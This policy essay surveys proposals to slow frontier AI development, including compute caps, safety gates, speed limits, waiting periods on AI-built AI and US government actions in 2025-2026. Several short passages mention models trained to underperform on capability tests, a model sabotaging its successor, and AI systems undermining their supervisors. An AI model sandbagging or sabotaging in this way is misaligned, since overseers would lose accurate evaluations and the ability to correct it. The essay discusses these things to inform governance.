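None of these proposals would restrict a hospital's or school's use of an existing model. On paper, then, limits on frontier development can spare ordinary uses, but whether they would in practice depends on the mechanism.

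### Leicht's three mechanisms

Supporters of pacing had mostly not said how it would work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack measures its supporters don't want and supporters claim benefits it wouldn't bring. He distinguishes three mechanisms (input limits, safety gates and speed limits) and thinks lasting pacing would use all three in sequence.

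He also thinks politicians will want to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good way to do it. Without one, they may shut down a laboratory or ban the deployment of new models. A deployment ban would stop customers from getting even harmless improvements. In an emergency, the axes could therefore move together because nobody had built separate controls.

### Input limits

An input limit restricts the resources that go into improving AI, above all computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed version on the same day as Leicht's essay. It begins with measurement:

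1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the time it took.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, because some chips do more work in an hour than others.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
4. The company publishes the share that went to each use, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

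A government, or the companies by agreement, could then cap the share for capability research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent a loss of control, so they would use the time to negotiate a more durable system.

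The cap would slow capability progress and probably help adoption. Customers would get more than two and a half times as much computing power, which could bring faster service and higher usage limits, though they would wait longer for better models. The scheme would not stop a company from releasing a model it has already built, which helps explain why input limits appeal to some people who dislike regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested moving some of his company's computing power from research to customers. Leicht sees a similar view in the investor David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement and would rather see the computing power go into good products.

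In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers instead was better only while capability research used less than about 64% of the total. Larsen and Dean's illustration starts at about that share.

Leicht thinks input limits are easy to game. The obvious way is to describe capability research as safety research, since better ways to control a model often make it more useful too. Larsen and Dean address this with a broad definition that counts any job that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. A customer's conversation also counts if the company later trains on it.

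The August proposal relies more on incentives. Companies would have to publish the results of their required safety research, along with most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. But too much openness might make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a small required share, such as 5%, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

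Capping capability research's share of a company's computing power also doesn't cap the amount it uses. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves capability research with a little under a quarter of its former computing power, but if the company's total doubled every year, it would be back to its original amount in about two years. The August proposal deals with this by having the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. A harder problem is that a constant share slows AI mostly at lower levels of capability. Lifland and colleagues most want the extra time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could do more of the safety research.

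### Safety gates

A safety gate is a standard that a company must meet before it can train or release a model. The effect on customers depends on where the government puts the gate. A gate before release can keep a finished model from them, whereas all existing models stay on sale if the gate comes before training. Amodei's November outline allows for both kinds of gate.

The AI Futures Project proposes an ambitious gate, a ceiling on risk. Several outside organisations would get employee-like access to each company and estimate the risk of its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. In the 18-month scenario that Gan's model also uses, Lifland and colleagues suggest that the ceiling could cut the chance of losing control from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.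 They equate the 40% with a risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

We can check that translation. If the risks are independent and each company runs a monthly risk *r*, then the total risk from *n* companies over *T* months is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*nT*)

With *r* = 1%, three companies and 17 months, the total is 40%, so the figures agree. But if pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6% a month. Lifland and colleagues admit that even 1% is enormous, noting that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

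A risk ceiling rewards companies for reducing risk, which is what the government wants. A company could keep advancing by choosing a safer but more expensive method. Unlike a cap on computing power, a risk ceiling would also give a company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor a reason to withdraw that model rather than just slow down.

The weakness of a risk ceiling is that nobody can measure the risk directly. Companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it dislikes. There is no clear way to prove that an assessor was biased. A cap on computing power, by contrast, is the same for everyone. Lifland expects disputed judgements under Amodei's version too, though he still prefers giving a government the power to block models over letting companies judge themselves. In August, his group called the risk ceiling the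 ideal system if done well, but by December he was arguing that caps on computing power were more promising for now.

Gates also depend on evaluators having access to the developer. As one reader told the AI Futures Project, Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it just when an audit was about to restrict training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter banks. Amodei's November outline would give evaluators a similar right.

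How much a safety gate slows progress depends on how hard its standard is to meet. If companies pass easily, capabilities advance as fast as before, and if no company can pass, the gate has the same effect as a pause. A legislator who sets a strict standard is therefore partly choosing a speed, even if she never mentions one.

### Speed limits

A speed limit caps how much progress is allowed in a given period. It resembles the adaptive limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, but in practice someone has to decide how to measure progress. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index or something like it, with some private benchmarks and more weight on dangerous abilities. Government staff or outside evaluators would test models inside each company, including unreleased ones.

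A company could cheat by training its models to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think evaluators could usually detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether it suddenly improves. A company could also exceed the limit by accident, because a training run may produce a more capable model than expected.

Pachocki has proposed a measure that companies can track during training. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its perplexity on text it hasn't seen is

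perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five it would have a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. So Pachocki's proposal combines a speed limit with a safety gate.

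Perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, as they appear to be, the gap equals about a year and a half of recent frontier progress. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems in keeping models under control.

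In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and would use it alongside other measures.

None of these limits governs when a company releases a model or who may use it. Customers would notice them mainly because models would improve more slowly. The AI Futures Project's third option and Amodei's waiting period would instead slow development by delaying the use of a new model to build its successor.

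### Pacing without safety rules, and safety rules without pacing

Leicht warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. A government could adopt either, both or neither. It could slow capability progress to give cybersecurity teams, legislators and ordinary users time to adapt, without requiring any particular safeguards. Or it could require safeguards and let companies that meet them go as fast as they like.

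| | Safety requirements | No safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Pacing** | Amodei in November 2026 | Zuckerberg comes closest |
| **No pacing** | Amodei in June 2026 | President Donald Trump, in public statements |

Amodei appears in two cells because he changed his position on only one of the choices. In June he had not called for slowing frontier development. He later did, and he kept his safety requirements.

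The cell for pacing alone is the hardest to fill. Moving Meta's computing power from research to serving customers would slow the company's progress without requiring any model to pass a test. But Zuckerberg was talking about his own company, not proposing a law, and Leicht mentions the cynical explanation that Meta is better at distributing ordinary products than at making breakthroughs. Trump belongs in the last cell because, as Stanton reports, he has dismissed calls for regulation, though his administration's treatment of particular models is harder to classify.

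An accelerationist might also choose pacing alone. Leicht argues that the worst outcome for a technological optimist is a government crackdown, in which officials nearly nationalise AI and decide who may build or use it. A crackdown becomes more likely if AI advances fast enough to frighten politicians. Rao (2026) summarises the idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

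The argument depends on how likely a crackdown is. Suppose pacing delays progress by one year and a crackdown would delay it by ten. An accelerationist should then support pacing only if it lowers the chance of a crackdown by more than ten percentage points. Nobody has measured that effect, and pacing might even make a crackdown easier by giving officials the tools to impose one.

### Who decides and who gains

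Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting Amodei, or the AI industry in general, decide how to slow development. When Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

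Amodei answers much of this in his November outline. He writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. He now wants legal duties for every frontier company and a government power to block models. But Karpf's point about motives still applies to the details of any law that AI companies help to write.

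Amodei believes that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. He also says that a company in second place can influence its rivals, though less strongly. Mowshowitz objects that a leader also speeds up the race, and he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed.

Critics also charge that pacing would protect the leading companies. Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. His claim that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" won't reassure them.

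The charge of protecting incumbents fits some mechanisms better than others. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capability research and a rival with half as many could use 75,000, so the leader would keep its two-to-one advantage. A common limit on capability would narrow the lead, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while its rivals caught up. Safety gates may favour large companies that can afford the tests, though a government could exempt developers of smaller models. A legislator who worries about incumbents therefore has a reason to prefer a common capability limit.

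The US government's legal power to pace AI development is also disputed. Lifland and colleagues think it could require pacing today with little preparation. A commenter on their post replied that no existing statute mentions the allocation of computing power or caps on capability, and that courts would probably resist a president who stretched emergency powers to cover them. The commenter expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years, allowing for a new law, a new agency and lawsuits. Another reader noted that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Both could be right, which is a good argument for drafting the law before an emergency. Politics may be the greater obstacle. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

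### Losing ground to China

The most common objection to slowing American AI development is that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods, so they would have less to copy if American development slowed. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

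They also argue that racing may not preserve the American lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American company built it. If companies improved their security while capabilities advanced more slowly, the United States could end up further ahead. Amodei would add export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

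These are reasonable replies to the fear that any slowdown would hand China the lead, but they support only a short slowdown. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. Lifland and colleagues think China would need roughly that long to catch up if America halted development. If either estimate is wrong, the slowdown could use up America's whole lead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long the slowdown should last. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed,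 he would resume development as slowly as he could without falling behind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also thinks the hardest questions are international. He is less pessimistic about regulation within one country, but still fairly pessimistic. Governments have one important source of leverage, because frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. He also thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and points out that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

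An international agreement could last for years or even decades, but Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies would meanwhile accumulate chips that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, they could switch all of those chips to capability research at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had slowed it.

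## AI used to build AI

Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a company uses its own models. A hospital that adopts a new model may help its patients but doesn't advance the frontier, whereas the company that built the model may produce the next one sooner by using it for research. The company's decision about adoption is therefore also a decision about the pace of capability, which makes this the hardest case for setting the axes separately. The economist Noah Smith, introducing a guest post by Tim Fist and others at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls it the biggest question in the pacing debate.

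### How the loop works

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help with each, which creates a loop:

1. A company trains a model that is better at research than its last one.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, choose experiments and interpret results.
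3. They find better training methods sooner than they would have with the old model.
4. The company uses those methods to train a stronger model, and the loop starts again.

Using AI to build AI is recursive self-improvement, though people still do part of the work. In its full form, AI would design, train and test its successor without them.

The loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose each new model makes research *f* times as fast as the last one did, while the next improvement takes *h* times as much work to find. Each round then takes *h*/*f* times as long as the one before. If the first round takes 12 months, *f* is 1.5 and *h* is 1.2, the next rounds take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If *h* is 1.8 instead, they take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, so progress slows even though each new model helps more than the last.

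Computing power could limit *f*, because a thousand AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Any work that AI doesn't speed up could also limit it. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double its speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning to argue that Anthropic's large rise in code output need not mean an equal rise in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree.

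### Measuring the loop

Benchmarks can show that a model is able to do a research task, but not how much a laboratory relies on it. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues therefore proposed more than a dozen metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. These are some of them:

| Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from writing code to checking it |
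| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people for the same progress |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to chips |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to research and how much to customers |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine the people supervising them |

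No single metric is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, it would be a bad sign if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work.

They also want to know whether oversight keeps up. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments to check, and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them more closely than human employees would tolerate. Automation could therefore make it harder for people to meet a safety requirement, even as the logs and monitoring make it easier for an auditor to enforce.

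### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed employee surveys and data on model performance, training computation and staffing.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If we simply divide up the extra 0.9 in that proportion, AI contributes about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times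 its earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research.

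Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing evidence that research is speeding up could speed it up further. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, which would avoid this problem but would leave the public to trust officials.

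Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already met it. An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval can't confirm this or rule it out.

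Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both point out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence or full recursive self-improvement within about a year. That extrapolation assumes that *h*/*f* stays below 1. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but one year of data from one company is a weak guide to how much harder the next improvements will be.

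### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the self-improvement happens without people.

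These accounts are partly compatible. AI could do a large share of the research while progress stays at its old rate, if progress would otherwise have slowed as improvements became harder to find. In the terms used above, *f* and *h* would then be about equal. A faster release schedule also isn't the same as faster capability progress, since the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. Three of them came out after Argon, so the October findings may not describe the work behind them.

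The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon itself. In October the company found no significant acceleration of its research, but in November its chief gave AI much of the credit for the whole Gemini 4 series, which includes Argon. To settle the matter, the company would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help. A company has reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about successful products.

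AI can help researchers decide what to try as well as write their code, so counting the code it writes wouldn't settle the question. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. Good predictions let researchers run fewer experiments, which matters a great deal when chips are scarce. But they don't show how much faster a laboratory would progress, because someone still has to come up with the ideas and the company still has to train the final model.

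The gap between METR's finding at Anthropic and Google DeepMind's October finding may be real, since the companies may differ in how well their models do research and how much they rely on those models. Without comparable figures from both, no one can tell how much of the gap comes from measurement. This may become harder to work out, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

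### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei said the company might lengthen its own wait over time.

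This rule formally governs internal use, but its purpose is to slow capability progress. To estimate by how much, suppose a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one. If they have to keep using the old one for *w* days, they lose *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days of progress.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
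|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

The wait slows research very little when each model is only slightly more useful for research than the last, and slows it more as the loop gets stronger. This suits a speed limit, because nobody has to measure the loop's strength first. The wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. Even if each model could build its successor in a day, a company could complete only about 24 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait is therefore weak protection against the fastest scenarios.

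The rule depends on the purpose of the work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use the new model during the wait, while researchers trying to make future models more capable can't. This gives safety work a short head start, but a company could pass off capability research as safety research, as it could under a cap on computing power. The logs that AI agents leave would at least let an auditor see what the model had worked on.

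The law would also need a precise trigger. Anthropic's rule covers a model that advances the frontier, and Amodei's legal version covers one that is significantly more capable than earlier models. A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant. Legislators could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total improvement since the last wait.

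Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model works differently, because it postpones the model itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", whereas Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They are measuring different things, since six weeks is a lot to give up when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the delay doesn't stop the research that goes into the training run. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders of its capability research, from other work to safety and security, which could slow its progress for longer than the delay does.

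None of this requires Anthropic to keep a model from customers. It has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. A company can evidently decide separately who may buy a model and whether its own researchers may build on it.

### Other couplings between the axes

Five other couplings are weaker than the research loop, and they don't all work in the same direction. In the table, a plus sign means that more of the first item leads to more of the second.

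| First thing | Second thing | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's use of its own model for research | Capability pace | + |
| Revenue from customers | Capability pace | + |
| Computing power for customers | Capability pace | − |
| Release | What people can do with an existing model | + |
| Release | Capabilities of rival companies | + |
| Slowing now | Ability to slow later | − |

Customers both speed up and slow down progress in AI capability. Their payments fund new chips, a process that Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes as a flywheel. Its figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, show frontier companies' revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But chips that are serving customers aren't available for experiments, so Zuckerberg's idea of moving computing power to customers would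 slow research at first.

Shifting computing power from research to customers can slow research at first and speed it up later. In an invented example, a company moves 10 chips from research to customers, and each year the extra profit buys 15 more chips, half of them for research. Compared with no move, research has 10 fewer chips in the first year and 2.5 fewer in the second, but 5 more in the third. Someone who supports more customer use because it slows the frontier could be right for two years and wrong afterwards. A government can stop higher earnings from expanding capability research by capping the computing power that goes to it. Investors can also pay for research when customers don't, so discouraging adoption would be an unreliable way to slow the frontier.

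A model's abilities can grow after release, as users find better ways to instruct it and connect it to other software. Halting training would therefore not completely stop capability progress. Tests before release may also underestimate what a model will eventually be able to do, and a model is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. Regulators can allow for this with a safety margin and repeated tests. These later gains mostly help adoption, because hospitals and firms could keep getting more out of existing models while frontier development slowed.

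Release also helps rivals through distillation, in which a rival sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without needing access to the stronger model's inner workings. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily judge how much distillation helps those companies, because they also do their own research.

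Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, brings followers closer to the frontier without advancing it, though a leader with rivals close behind has more reason to hurry. Keeping a model private would prevent most distillation, but the owner can still use the model to speed up its own research. A rule that only delayed release would therefore leave the most important feedback loop, AI helping to build better AI, running where outsiders can't see it. A government worried about both distillation and internal research needs one rule for release and another for internal use.

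Slowing now can also make it harder to slow later, partly because companies may accumulate unused chips, as Lifland and colleagues warn. If a company's chip supply doubled every year during a two-year freeze, it could quadruple the number of chips it uses for capability research on the day the freeze ended. Political support may also fade, especially if voters see no danger during the slowdown or if China catches up. A government that can get only one year of delay should therefore choose carefully when to use it. Lifting the limits gradually would weaken this link between slowing now and slowing later.

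Governments can therefore manage these five couplings with additional rules, at some expense. The research loop is different because no subsidy or tax can separate a laboratory's use of its model for capability research from the resulting progress. The spillover there is 1, and in the earlier example of two uses under one dial, a second control added nothing at that value.

That is true only inside the laboratory. A hospital that uses the same model to read scans doesn't train its successor, so a government can restrict one use and leave the other alone. The boundary is less clear for software companies, whose ordinary programming tools are also useful for AI research. For now, frontier development needs so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and a regulator can identify them. If researchers found a way to build frontier models with far fewer chips, any customer with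 a good coding model could do the same work, and slowing frontier development without restricting ordinary use would be much harder.

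## United States policy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the companies that could run this research loop are American, so the US government has more direct power over frontier development than any other government. Observers disagree about whether it has used that power to speed up development or slow it down. Donald Trump's administration took office promising to get out of the AI industry's way and was called "accelerationist", but a 404 Media headline called Trump a "decel president". Each label fits some of the administration's actions since then.

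### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Agencies would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supplies, which helps companies train stronger models. They would find and remove rules that hold AI back, and set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try AI products under lighter rules. The plan also favoured open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

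The plan named slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as the main bottleneck, ahead of any shortage of models or tools. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The plan did call for safety research into how models work and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. But no company had to pass a test before training or releasing a model. So in July 2025, "accelerationist" was a fair description of federal policy on nearly every axis.

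### State laws and attempts to override them

After the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, several states passed laws that addressed different parts of AI policy.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets safety requirements for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

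In August 2025, Illinois passed a sector rule that bans using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling. A second California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to software.

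California's SB 53 and Illinois's ban on AI therapy regulate different things. A company could obey SB 53 and still release a much stronger model every month, while the Illinois ban applies even to a therapist that runs on an old, weak model.

A federal law that cancelled all state AI laws would remove state safety requirements and sector rules together, so it is one of the few policies that "fast or slow" describes well. Trump tried a weaker version by executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so he had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but spare some subjects, including child safety, which meant that even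 an administration that wanted fewer rules everywhere had begun to treat them differently by subject.

### The June 2026 executive order

Federal policy on release changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process with three main steps:

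1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. Taking part is voluntary, and under one clause, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

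The order also promotes adoption by requiring agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Giving defenders a model before potential attackers can use it is a small-scale example of differential development. It requires temporarily delaying wider release while speeding up adoption by defenders. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, read the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with security risks it could no longer ignore.

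### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a binding export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is the general-use version, with the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

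The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

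Access came back in stages. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 1 July Fable returned worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

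The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this covers access to a model. The government could more plausibly have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. However, the entry that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, belonged to a Biden-era rule. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025 in the name of speed, so the administration had to improvise when it wanted to impose a restriction.

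The episode is also an example of coupling. A restriction on foreigners became a restriction on everyone because Anthropic had no immediate way to apply it more narrowly. The rule also covered the company's foreign staff, so a restriction on access affected its research. The effect on the pace of capability progress was probably small. If the new models made research 1.1 times as fast as the old ones did, going without them for 19 days would delay progress by less than two days. If they made it twice as fast, the delay would be nine and a half days. Anthropic's American researchers could presumably keep using the models, so the actual delay would be shorter.

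### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day about 20 companies got access.

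OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

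If a company has three months to earn back its training costs before rivals catch up, in line with Dean Ball's argument, the 13-day delay used up about a seventh of that time, though the 20 or so early customers were presumably paying. If every rival waited equally long, each company's lead would last about as long as before, because the model that ended it would also arrive late. A rule that covers everyone therefore takes away less of the money for the next model than a request to one company does. The summer's restrictions came case by case, which costs developers more than a general rule with the same delay.

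### A licensing system in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress argued that these steps add up to a "de facto AI model licensing system". The administration had finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. De Mooy (2026) had complained about the secrecy two months earlier in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

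In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The use of export controls against Anthropic then serves as a threat to other AI companies. OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

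Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology and markets, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The paper argues that the June order had become an involuntary preapproval system, as its author had predicted.

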